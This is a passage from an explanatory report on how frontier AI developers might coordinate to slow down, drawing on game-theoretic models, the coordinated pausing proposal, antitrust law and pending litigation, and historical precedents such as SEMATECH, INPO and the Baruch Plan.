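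The original numbers change if each developer owns a share s of the other's gains and keeps the rest of its own. If B is careful, A still gets 6 from being careful but gets 9(1 − s) + s, or 9 − 8s, from rushing, so care is better once s exceeds 0.375. If B rushes, A gets 1 + 8s from being careful and 3 from rushing, so care is better once s exceeds 0.25. Above 0.375, care is therefore the best choice whatever the other developer does. Between 0.25 and 0.375, each developer does better by doing the opposite of the other, so one may rush while the other is careful.

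Askell and colleagues also mention agreements to share the winner's gains as a way to ease the problem. But a share of 0.375 is a lot to ask, because each company would have to give more than a third of its gains to its main competitor.

A fine could work instead. Suppose a monitor catches a rusher with probability p and fines it 5. If B is careful, rushing brings A 9 − 5p on average, so care is better for A once p exceeds 0.6. If B rushes, p only has to exceed 0.4. The monitor would therefore have to catch more than three rushers in five for care to be better whatever B does. With a larger fine, it could catch fewer, as long as the average penalty stayed above 3.

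Real developers also compete repeatedly, so a company that rushes now can expect its rivals to rush later. If two developers start out careful, and each would rush in every later round once the other had rushed, being careful is the better choice as long as the chance of another round is above one half. Askell and colleagues expect repetition to make cooperation easier, but warn that very rapid progress would make the race more like a single round. A developer that thought it was close to full recursive self-improvement might well conclude that the current round was the last.

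### What the example leaves out

If the monitor also fines careful developers by mistake, with probability f, then p, the probability that it catches a rusher, has to exceed f by more than 0.6. If it wrongly fines one careful developer in five, for example, it has to catch over 80% of rushers. Mistakes are likely because nobody has drawn a clear line between care and haste. Askell and colleagues point out that a company may neglect safety without intending to, and that its rivals may be unable to tell whether it is keeping an agreement.

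The example also gives both developers the same payoffs. A developer that thinks it is ahead might expect 12 from rushing alone. A fine of 5 wouldn't deter it then, even if the monitor caught every rusher, and it would need a share of about 0.55, which means caring more about its rival's gains than its own. Both developers may believe they are ahead, since each sees its own unreleased models but not the other's.

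A leader that is sure of winning has little to gain from a partnership, but also little reason to rush. The worrying case is a leader that is mistakenly sure it will win. Such a leader probably isn't common today, if Amodei is right that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Finally, the example has only two developers. A third that stayed outside the agreement could overtake them both, and would gain more if they slowed down further. A and B might therefore refuse to sign until everyone else had, which would let the last company demand better terms.

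### Coordinated pausing

In 2023 the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) published a scheme that would take away most of the reward for rushing alone. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, propose five steps:

1. Developers or outside assessors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security flaws or helping to develop biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops building and releasing similar models, restricts access to those already on the market and publishes no related research.
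3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause work on their own similar models.
4. The first developer investigates, perhaps with outside help, and adds safeguards.
5. Developers resume once they reach a safety threshold, which might be stricter than the test that set off the pause.

Under this scheme, a developer would have to stop work if a rival's model failed a test, so it would have a reason to share safety methods with its rivals. It would also have a reason to stay out, because a rival's carelessness could delay its work by months. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, which differ in who enforces the pause.

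| Version | Who checks | Who decides when to resume | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | The public and whistleblowers | Each developer | Developers can ignore the pressure |
| Pausing agreement | The other developers | The developers together | A member can pay the penalty and carry on |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all | The auditor | Developers may not trust one body with so much power |
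| Legal requirement | A regulator | The regulator | Laws take time, and companies may lobby to weaken them |

They consider the mutual auditor the most promising compromise and think the law should eventually require pauses. They also warn that competition law may hinder a joint slowdown.

A leader could abuse the scheme by dishonestly triggering a pause to hold up its competitors, and a developer that had fallen behind might want one to catch up. Alaga and Schuett suggest transparent tests and protection for whistleblowers, since faking a failure would probably take several teams. Honest false alarms would be harder to deal with. Each one would cost every member money, and after a few, people might stop believing the warnings. A high threshold for pausing would prevent that but could let a dangerous model through, and Alaga and Schuett don't say where the threshold should be.

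Alaga and Schuett thought it unlikely that China would catch up during a pause, partly because American export controls limited its access to chips and partly because Chinese companies had less incentive to build frontier models. The second reason now looks weak. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, from summer 2026, describes Chinese models with downloadable weights as closing the gap. Amodei puts the American lead at rarely more than six to twelve months. A pause of a few weeks would fit within that lead, but repeated long pauses might not.

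### How developers have behaved

Many people at the leading companies describe a situation much like the one in the models. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the employees' statement from July, says that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Yet OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed down unilaterally, which is not what we would expect under such pressure.

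Amodei took the first unilateral step in September, when he committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, on the same day, Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment. This step fits the "low exposure" condition because a company can admit evaluators without slowing its training.

OpenAI's training pause that month was more expensive, but it followed an accident. Altman had said that shifting the focus to safety would have a cost but would be worth it to maintain confidence that American companies develop AI responsibly, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). A disaster at one company could lead to strict laws or lost customers for all of them, so developers may gain more from care, and less from rushing, than in the invented example.

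Anthropic's delay is a better test, since no accident forced it. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Anthropic wants to use the delay, which is to last at least six weeks, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

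The company's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose 15.9% that day. Other news could have moved them, so the rise doesn't prove that investors reward caution, but it is evidence against the idea that shareholders would never tolerate a delay.

How much Anthropic gave up is less clear. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would use the time and compute for later stages of training. Another replied that somebody would probably blow the whistle if the delay were a cover for racing ahead.

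### What can one company achieve alone?

Anthropic has delayed one training run while its other research continues, and the delay may make very little difference to when dangerous AI arrives. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 according to Axios' *First look* (2026), estimated the effect using its model of AI progress. In the model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which the group thinks is a slight underestimate (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

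The estimate depends on a model of a process that nobody has observed, so the exact number deserves little weight. If continued research makes up for most of the lost time, Anthropic may have given up much less than six weeks of its lead. The delay could still be worthwhile if it keeps thieves from copying the new model's weights, a benefit that the number of days doesn't include.

Amodei also promised that, as an experiment, Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to improve the capabilities of later ones. Lifland thinks this could matter more. He estimates that if Anthropic kept waiting 14 days each time while AI was speeding up its own development, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The mathematician Olle Häggström is less impressed in *Dario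 Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and now thinks that slowing to 85 would have been a more accurate comparison.

Anthropic hopes to have more effect by setting an example that rivals copy. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in those practices. He thinks this works best for the leading company, but admits that leading also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's example therefore encourages rivals to race towards both superintelligence and better safety. So far, rivals seem to copy measures quickly when they are easy to adopt.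 OpenAI called for limits on superintelligence within hours of Amodei's announcement, but did not announce a matching delay.

A company that thinks it is the most careful developer has a further reason not to stop. Suppose it believes that AI has an 80% chance of going well if the company builds AGI first and a 60% chance if somebody else does. These are one commenter's illustrative figures, also from the discussion of StanislavKrym's post. On those odds, dropping out would make the world less safe. But several developers can each believe they are the most careful, and they can't all be right. The same belief could keep a company out of a joint project if it expected its partners to lower its standards.

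The extra year or two that Amodei hopes to gain is also much longer than any one company's lead. He proposes a law requiring all developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for capabilities research. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, because researchers would keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement.

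## When have competing companies pooled their work, and what does the law allow?

American chipmakers pooled some of their research in the 1980s because they were losing to Japanese rivals, and American nuclear operators have inspected one another's plants since an accident at one plant threatened the whole industry. Antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that reduce competition, but it allowed both of these arrangements. It would probably also allow AI companies to test models together and share safety research. An agreement to slow down is much harder to defend, and in September 2026 customers sued four developers for allegedly making one.

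### Chipmakers and SEMATECH

By the mid-1980s, Japanese companies had overtaken American ones in memory chips, and American officials worried about depending on foreign suppliers for military electronics. In 1987, fourteen American chipmakers, including Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments, founded a research consortium called SEMATECH. The Department of Defense gave it about $100 million a year, which the members matched. Each member paid 1% of its chip sales, up to $15 million, and lent engineers to the consortium's site in Austin, Texas. Foreign-owned companies could not join.

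SEMATECH's founders wanted it to develop better ways of making chips and test them on its own production line. But manufacturing is one of the main things chipmakers compete on. A company that gets more working chips out of each silicon wafer can make a much larger profit than a rival selling similar chips. The members with the best methods therefore had the most to lose by sharing them, and they held back, as Grindley, Mowery and Silverman describe in *SEMATECH and Collaborative Research* (1994).

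SEMATECH responded by paying makers of chip production equipment to improve their machines, and it tested the results. Every member bought such machines, so every member gained without having to show the others how it used them. Some members disliked the change, and LSI Logic and Micron left in 1992, followed by Harris in 1993. T. J. Rodgers, whose company Cypress Semiconductor had never joined, complained that members were getting new machines before anyone else. Cohere's chief executive now has a similar fear about AI standards written by the largest developers.

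Irwin and Klenow, in *High-Tech R&D Subsidies* (1996), tested two theories of how the SEMATECH consortium affected its members' research spending. One was that companies spend too little on research because rivals will copy the results, so a consortium could commit them all to spending more. The other was that companies waste money solving the same problems separately, so a consortium would let them spend less. Irwin and Klenow compared the share of sales that members and other chipmakers spent on research before and after SEMATECH began. They estimated that it led members to cut their total research spending by about $300 million a year, or roughly 9%.

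This supports the second theory, though members had chosen to join and may have differed from other chipmakers in ways the comparison missed. It also casts doubt on the need for the subsidy, since members should have been willing to pay for SEMATECH themselves if it was saving them money. They did keep it going after federal funding ended in 1996. By then, American chipmakers had recovered much of their market share, but a trade agreement with Japan and Intel's success in microprocessors also helped, so it is hard to say how much of the recovery was due to SEMATECH.

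AI companies' training methods are the equivalent of manufacturing secrets, and the companies would probably guard them at least as closely. The equivalent of better machines might be tests for dangerous capabilities, or data centres that are harder to break into. But Irwin and Klenow's result suggests a risk in pooling safety research. A company that learns more from each dollar might spend the savings on more safety work or on making its models more capable.

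### Nuclear operators and their inspectors

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open and the operators misread what was happening. Operators at an Ohio plant, Davis-Besse, had faced much the same fault 18 months earlier and dealt with it safely, but nobody had passed on a clear warning. By the end of the year, the companies that ran America's nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to share such lessons and to inspect one another.

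They did this because the accident had hurt all of them, even those that ran their plants well. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, stopped licensing new reactors for about a year and ordered expensive changes to existing ones. Federal law also makes every reactor operator contribute to compensation if an accident at any plant causes more damage than that plant's own insurance covers. Joseph Rees called his history of INPO *Hostages of Each Other* (1994).

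A team of INPO staff and employees of other operators visits each plant about every two years. The inspectors watch people at work, read maintenance records and compare what they find with INPO's standards, which go beyond the legal minimum. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). It doesn't publish the ratings, but it discusses them at a yearly meeting of chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant has to face the others.

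Secrecy makes plant staff more willing to admit mistakes, but it also keeps people who live near a plant from learning that it has a poor rating. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could withhold INPO's reports from a campaign group, because INPO had supplied them voluntarily and didn't normally make them public.

INPO cannot fine an operator or close a plant, so it relies on others for much of its influence. The operators' mutual insurer takes INPO's ratings into account when it sets premiums. INPO also relies on the NRC's power to shut plants down. For years it had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania with little effect. In 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner a scathing report on its management, and the company's top executives soon left.

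Unplanned reactor shutdowns became much rarer over the next two decades, though INPO may not deserve all the credit because the NRC tightened its own rules in the same period. Peer inspection can also miss serious damage. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant found that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's lid, which neither INPO nor the NRC had noticed.

### When pooling works

The two cases suggest three conditions that help rivals to cooperate.

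| Condition | SEMATECH | INPO | Frontier AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shared threat | Japanese competition | An accident at any plant | An accident at any company, though each also threatens the others' business |
| Work remote from what members sell | Only after the turn to suppliers | Yes, since operators rarely competed for customers | Yes for security and safety tests; no for the pace of development |
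| An outside enforcer | None, but federal money | The NRC and the insurer | None with similar powers |

SEMATECH didn't need an enforcer because its members wanted what it produced and could leave if they didn't. INPO tells companies things they don't want to hear, and Peach Bottom suggests that it would be much weaker without the NRC. An AI consortium that developed safety tests could perhaps work like SEMATECH, but one that judged whether a member was being careless would need the backing of a regulator more like the NRC. Neither the White House Accord nor the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI provides that backing.

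Unlike AI companies, most nuclear operators in 1979 also had a regional monopoly and prices set by state officials, so an engineer from one plant could inspect another without learning anything that would help to win its customers. An OpenAI engineer who inspected Anthropic's next model could learn a great deal that would help OpenAI compete. Embedded evaluators from outside the industry avoid this problem, but a company then learns less from how its rivals work.

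### What American antitrust law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts condemn a few kinds of agreement between competitors outright, or "per se", including agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. Companies can't defend such an agreement by pointing to their good intentions. Courts judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

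A court can find a violation of Section 1 of the Sherman Act only if there was an agreement. Anthropic's decision to delay its next model therefore carries little legal risk if Anthropic made it alone. If Anthropic had promised OpenAI the delay in exchange for an equally long one, a court might see two competitors limiting output.

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) both enforce the law, but only the Justice Department can bring criminal cases. State attorneys general and private parties can sue too, so a friendly administration in Washington can't remove the risk of a lawsuit by promising not to sue. A private party that wins usually collects three times its losses. If a court found that an agreed slowdown had cost each of 20 million subscribers $10, the companies would owe $600 million instead of $200 million.

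### The research acts of 1984 and 1993

In 1984 Congress made it legally safer for competitors to do joint research and development by passing the National Cooperative Research Act. In 1993 it extended the act to joint production and renamed it the National Cooperative Research and Production Act (NCRPA).

The Act guarantees that courts will judge a qualifying joint venture by the rule of reason, but it doesn't exempt anyone from antitrust law. If the partners notify the Justice Department and the FTC, anyone who wins a case against them over the venture can collect only actual losses, not three times as much. Partners who win in court may also be able to recover their legal fees.

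The Act defines a joint venture broadly, to include experimenting, building and testing prototypes, exchanging research information and running shared facilities. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025), the most thorough study of how these rules apply to AI companies, points out two limits. The Act guarantees the rule of reason only to people making or carrying out a contract, so an informal understanding between researchers may not qualify. It also doesn't cover agreements to divide a market or restrict what each partner sells, and it covers exchanges of information about costs, prices or marketing only if the venture reasonably requires them.

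Since 1993 the definition has also included "the production of a product, process, or service", so several companies that built one AI model together could claim the Act's protection. But the Act limits damages for joint production only if the main production facilities are in the United States and any foreign partners come from countries whose antitrust law treats American companies equally in such ventures. A consortium that trained its model in Canada or Switzerland would lose the limit on damages.

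The rule of reason could be a bigger problem for such a project, because a joint AGI project would be harder to defend as good for competition the better it was at ending the race. Two small developers that pooled their work might create a stronger competitor. But if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind built all their future models together, customers would lose most of the competition at the frontier. The government could also challenge that project under merger law.

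### Which kinds of safety work are risky?

Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, thinks most safety cooperation would survive a legal challenge. The risk depends on what companies tell one another and whether they remain free to compete.

Joint testing is among the legally safest kinds of collaboration. Felstead (*How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, 2026) thinks the NCRPA would probably cover two companies that design tests for dangerous behaviour together or agree on how to measure a model's resistance to attack. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models already on sale. Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may have been a reason, but security and commercial secrecy would be enough to explain it. A company that tested a rival's unreleased models would learn more about the rival's plans, including how good its next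 product would be.

Sharing information about accidents, jailbreaks or safety methods carries a similar risk. A warning that a certain kind of training makes models deceptive helps a rival avoid the same mistake. If the warning also reveals that the sender's next model will be three months late, the rival can delay its own release or raise its prices. Companies can reduce this risk by removing dates and prices from what they share, or by sending reports through a third party such as the Frontier Model Forum. Removing commercial information is harder when companies share access to an unreleased model.

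Pooled compute means sharing chips for safety research. Felstead argues that this would allow more intensive testing and help smaller developers, which often can't spare the chips. Because the NCRPA covers shared research facilities, a common cluster for safety work looks fairly low in antitrust risk. The risk would grow if the partners also agreed on how much compute each could buy for itself, because that would limit how fast they could improve their products.

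Courts usually apply the rule of reason to technical standards too, and a 2004 amendment extended the NCRPA to organisations that develop them. The amendment protects the organisation itself, not the companies taking part. To qualify, an organisation has to be open, balance the interests of those affected and allow appeals. A standards authority run by three large developers would have trouble meeting those conditions if companies like Cohere had no say.

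A safety purpose doesn't make it legal for competitors to fix prices or divide up customers. Felstead gives the example of two companies that agree not to sell their safest models below a certain price, so that both can afford more safety research. A court would probably treat that as ordinary price fixing. It would probably also condemn a deal in which one company served businesses and the other consumers, even if the aim was to avoid duplicated work.

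### Why an agreed pause is the hardest case

By June 2026, Anthropic had said it expected to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, replied that the company's lawyers might have good reason to advise against it. Developers that agree to stop training and releasing models are agreeing to limit output, and courts normally condemn such agreements without considering the reasons for them.

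Felstead applies this to the coordinated pausing scheme proposed by Alaga and Schuett, in which a dangerous result at one company leads the others to pause as well. If each company decides for itself under public pressure, there is no agreement and little antitrust risk. A contract between the companies carries the most risk. Separate contracts with the same auditor are easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still stop another company's work. A legal requirement to pause would not violate antitrust law.

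A 1984 Supreme Court case about college football gives some support to the mutual auditor. The Court declined to condemn the sport's television rules outright, because teams have to agree on some things to have any games to sell, but it still struck the rules down under the rule of reason. AI companies could argue that their industry also needs some common rules. The comparison is rather weak, though, because each company can clearly make and sell a model without the others' agreement.

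The features that would make a pause work would also create legal trouble. Rivals will trust a pause more if it has written commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating. Felstead points out that these features would help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed and what it contained. A vague understanding would be harder to attack in court but easier to cheat on.

An agreement that avoids outright condemnation might still be illegal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court called this a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Under the rule of reason, a defendant has to show that an agreement helps competition in some way and can't argue that competition itself is too dangerous. AI companies might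 reply that customers won't buy AI they don't trust, so common safeguards enlarge the market. That argument could work for a shared test but is less convincing for an agreement to stop selling better models.

Felstead acknowledges that a court might be more lenient about AI, because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had never bought the product. No court has decided the question, and a company would have to risk years of litigation to get an answer.

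The same problem affects OpenAI's old promise to stop competing with a careful rival that was close to AGI and help it instead. OpenAI could decide alone to stop competing, but the rival would presumably have to accept the help, and Felstead thinks that deal might count as an agreement to limit output.

### The September lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they argue that slower progress makes a subscription worth less.

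The case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, rests on what the companies' leaders said in public. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs treat Amodei's September essay as an offer and the other leaders' supportive replies as acceptance. Their complaint cites no leaked emails or confidential witnesses, and doesn't allege that the safety concerns are fake. Amodei had written that some discussions would need a waiver from antitrust law, and the plaintiffs use this as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk.

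That looks like weak evidence of an agreement. Amodei did not say how long anyone should slow down or by how much, and the others did not promise to match him. People can endorse the same idea without agreeing to act on it together. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been holding private talks for weeks, and if the case gets far enough for the plaintiffs to demand documents, they may learn what was said in those talks. Even a weak case could make company lawyers wary of further meetings.

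The plaintiffs say they do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation or an exemption. American courts generally protect such joint lobbying, even when the companies would profit from the resulting law. So rivals can campaign together for a compulsory slowdown with much less legal risk than if they agreed among themselves to slow down.

### Do AI companies need an exemption?

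AI company leaders disagree about whether they need an antitrust waiver to work together. Fortune reports that Amodei wrote in his September essay that the government need not take part in talks between developers but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that "we do not believe we need to wait for an anti-trust exemption" or for legislation before starting work. OpenAI's Lehane also saw no need for a waiver.

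Altman and Amodei disagree less than it seems, and both could be right about the kind of cooperation they had in mind. Altman was writing about work that would give people confidence in AI companies' safety. OpenAI can admit outside evaluators without consulting anyone, and it can probably discuss tests and accidents with its rivals under existing law. Amodei also wants developers to agree on limits to the rate of progress, which carries the greatest legal risk. OpenAI's November 2026 proposal for agreed limits on how capable AI may become would carry the same risk unless a law imposed the limits.

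Government approval helps only if it takes the right legal form. The White House Accord is voluntary, so a company could not defend an agreement with a rival by saying the law required it.

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed a narrow antitrust exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal their data. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. A 2015 law set a precedent by exempting companies that exchange information about cybersecurity threats. As Claims Journal describes it, though, the Banks–Schiff proposal covers only information sharing, which is already one of the legally safer activities, and would not protect an agreed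 pause.

Felstead would go further and amend the NCRPA to cover pauses. The companies would have to show that a pause reduced a specific risk, and the pause would have to be transparent, limited in time and open to review. This would let competitors respond to a dangerous discovery without giving them a general right to slow down together. The amendment might not cover the slowdown that Amodei wants, which would respond to the overall speed of progress rather than a particular discovery.

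Regulators could also help without a new law. In December 2024, the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their joint guidelines on cooperation between competitors, and they have since opened an inquiry into what should replace them. Under the old guidelines, the agencies said they would not challenge most research ventures if at least three independent efforts could substitute for them. A project including most of the frontier developers would probably have failed that test. A company can also ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan. The department may say whether it intends to sue, or it may decline to answer. Even if it says it doesn't intend to sue, it could change its mind, and private plaintiffs would not be bound by its answer.

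In March 2026, Felstead took some hope from Andrew Ferguson's earlier vote against withdrawing the old guidelines. Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, has since sounded less sympathetic. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that he doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation while seeking permission to agree on limits. The Trump administration called their request "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360 describes the request as a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, which is much broader than a waiver for certain conversations.

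Other critics agree with the administration on this point. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. But Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put the question to a group of unnamed antitrust experts. Most opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries have a long history of using safety as an excuse for standards that restrict competition. Another thought regulation was the answer, because the developers had shown they couldn't be relied on to protect the public. The Chamber is a business lobby and chose the experts, but their answers fit Felstead's analysis fairly well.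 Guidance would be enough for testing and research, but for a long slowdown, a law that binds every developer would be safer than letting a few of them make a deal.

### European law

The European Union also forbids agreements that restrict competition, but its treaty lets companies defend one by showing that it promotes technical or economic progress and gives consumers a fair share of the benefit. The restrictions must also be indispensable to achieving those benefits, and some competition must remain. A block exemption clears many joint research projects in advance, but competitors generally qualify only if their combined market share is no more than 25%, a limit the leading AI developers could easily exceed.

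European regulators have punished companies for agreeing to hold technology back. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding with Daimler over systems that clean diesel exhaust. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the collusion. The companies could legally have worked together on the technology, but they had also agreed not to compete by cleaning exhaust better than the law required. Unlike their agreement, an AI pause would aim to make products safer, but it would still be an agreement to withhold better technology.

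Europe can avoid some of these problems by making safety work compulsory. Felstead notes that the EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks, so companies don't need to agree among themselves to do this. If they agree to do more, those that sell in both the US and Europe would have to satisfy both American and European rules, and an American waiver would not bind the European Commission.

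## When have enemy states shared safety technology, and when did they refuse?

Governments can cooperate without worrying about antitrust law, but they have armies and military secrets to protect. The United States and the Soviet Union tried in 1946 to put atomic energy under joint control and failed, partly because each wanted the other to give something up first. They later managed some smaller exchanges that didn't require either country to give up a weapon. American officials told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, and in 1988 each country measured a nuclear explosion on the other's territory.

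### A plan for international ownership

In January 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, a State Department committee under Dean Acheson asked five consultants to work out how an international body could control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, the head of a federal power company, chaired the group, and its members included Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the bomb. Their work became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

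Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) concluded unanimously in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* that a ban on atomic weapons policed by inspectors would fail. The mines and plants that supply a power station also supply most of what a bomb needs, so inspectors would have to work out what the owner intended. A single uranium enrichment plant would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to question staff of every rank. Few good scientists would want such a dreary job, yet without them the inspectors would soon know less than the people they were watching. Any country that suspected its neighbours of cheating would have a reason to cheat too.

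Barnard and colleagues proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would do the dangerous work itself. It would control the world's uranium, run the enrichment plants and the reactors that make plutonium, and carry out all research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies could still use radioactive tracers, small research reactors and some kinds of power station under licence.

This would make cheating much easier to spot. If only the Authority may mine uranium, any other mine is illegal, and inspectors don't have to work out whether its purpose is peaceful. The Authority would also attract better scientists than a police force could, and by doing advanced research it would learn what a secret weapons programme might look like.

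A country could still seize the Authority's plants on its own soil. The consultants proposed spreading plants and stockpiles around the world, so that a seizure would warn other countries and leave them with plants of their own. The plan thus relied on no country having bombs and on several being able to build them at short notice.

The United States would hand over its advantages in stages, starting with some theory during the negotiations, then industrial methods once the Authority was ready to run plants, and finally the design of the bomb. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures might shorten a well-equipped country's five-year weapons programme by up to a year. Meanwhile, the United States could keep making bombs until a date the plan left open. If the scheme collapsed halfway, the United States would still be ahead. This reassured Americans but gave the Soviet Union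 an obvious reason for suspicion.

### The Baruch Plan and the Soviet reply

Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised several presidents, presented the American proposal to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. He kept most of the consultants' plan but made one major change, adding swift and certain punishment for violations such as possessing a bomb or seizing one of the Authority's plants. The consultants had said nothing about enforcement to avoid suggesting that they mistrusted the Soviet Union, according to OSTI's *international control*, a US government history.

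Baruch also wanted to stop the five permanent members of the Security Council from vetoing punishment, because a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months, which left little time for debate (Baruch, 1946, *The Baruch Plan*). Under his plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was working.

Five days later, the Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, proposed nearly the opposite order. Under his treaty banning atomic weapons, countries would destroy their bombs within three months of ratification and pass laws within six months to punish violations on their own territory. The treaty included no international inspection, so the United States would have had to disarm and then trust the Soviet government to police itself.

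Each side was asking the other to give up its main protection first. Bertrand Goldschmidt, who advised the French delegation, describes the quarrel in his 1986 article *A forerunner of the NPT?*. The United States was cutting its conventional forces and relied on the bomb to counter the Soviet army in Europe. The Soviet Union relied on keeping the locations of its factories and bases secret to protect itself from an American atomic attack. He points out that a global survey of uranium would have brought foreigners into the Soviet Union long before the Americans had to surrender a bomb.

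Some of these concessions would also have been harder to take back than others. The United States could have rebuilt its bombs after destroying them, but the Soviet Union could not have made American planners forget where its mines and factories were. The United States also could not have taken back technical secrets once it had shared them. Barnard and colleagues had left the hardest part, the order of the steps, to diplomats as a separate matter. They wrote that it "may be decisive for the acceptability of the international controls" but would not affect whether the controls worked.

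The commission approved the principles of the American plan on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote had little practical effect, because the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council.

In June 1947 Gromyko improved the Soviet offer by proposing an International Control Commission that would inspect mines and nuclear plants periodically, check their accounts and stocks, and investigate suspected violations. Countries would keep their own facilities, and the inspectors could only recommend action to the Security Council, where the veto would still apply. The Soviet Union still insisted that the ban on atomic weapons take effect before the treaty on inspection.

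Goldschmidt helped write the reply that rejected this offer. He and three other experts objected that periodic visits would neither stop countries from diverting material nor find secret plants, and that no country would give up its bombs without assurance that others couldn't make them. The commission voted the proposals down by nine to two in April 1948, and in May, after more than 200 meetings, it reported that further talks were useless.

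### Could better terms have worked?

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) covers 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and includes two explanations for the failure of the American plan. Boudreaux and colleagues think the Soviet Union rejected it because it seemed designed to make American dominance permanent. They conclude that an AI proposal that locks in one country's lead will not look fair to that country's rivals. Zaidi and Dafoe put more weight on growing Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics.

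The other explanation is that no terms would have satisfied Stalin. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch's speech, he had started a crash programme to build a bomb. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, which show that both men followed the talks closely. In November 1946 Molotov suggested adding international inspection to the Soviet position because the Americans were criticising its absence, and Stalin agreed. This looks more like an effort to win an argument than a decision to open the country. Forty years later, Gromyko wrote that he was certain Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb.

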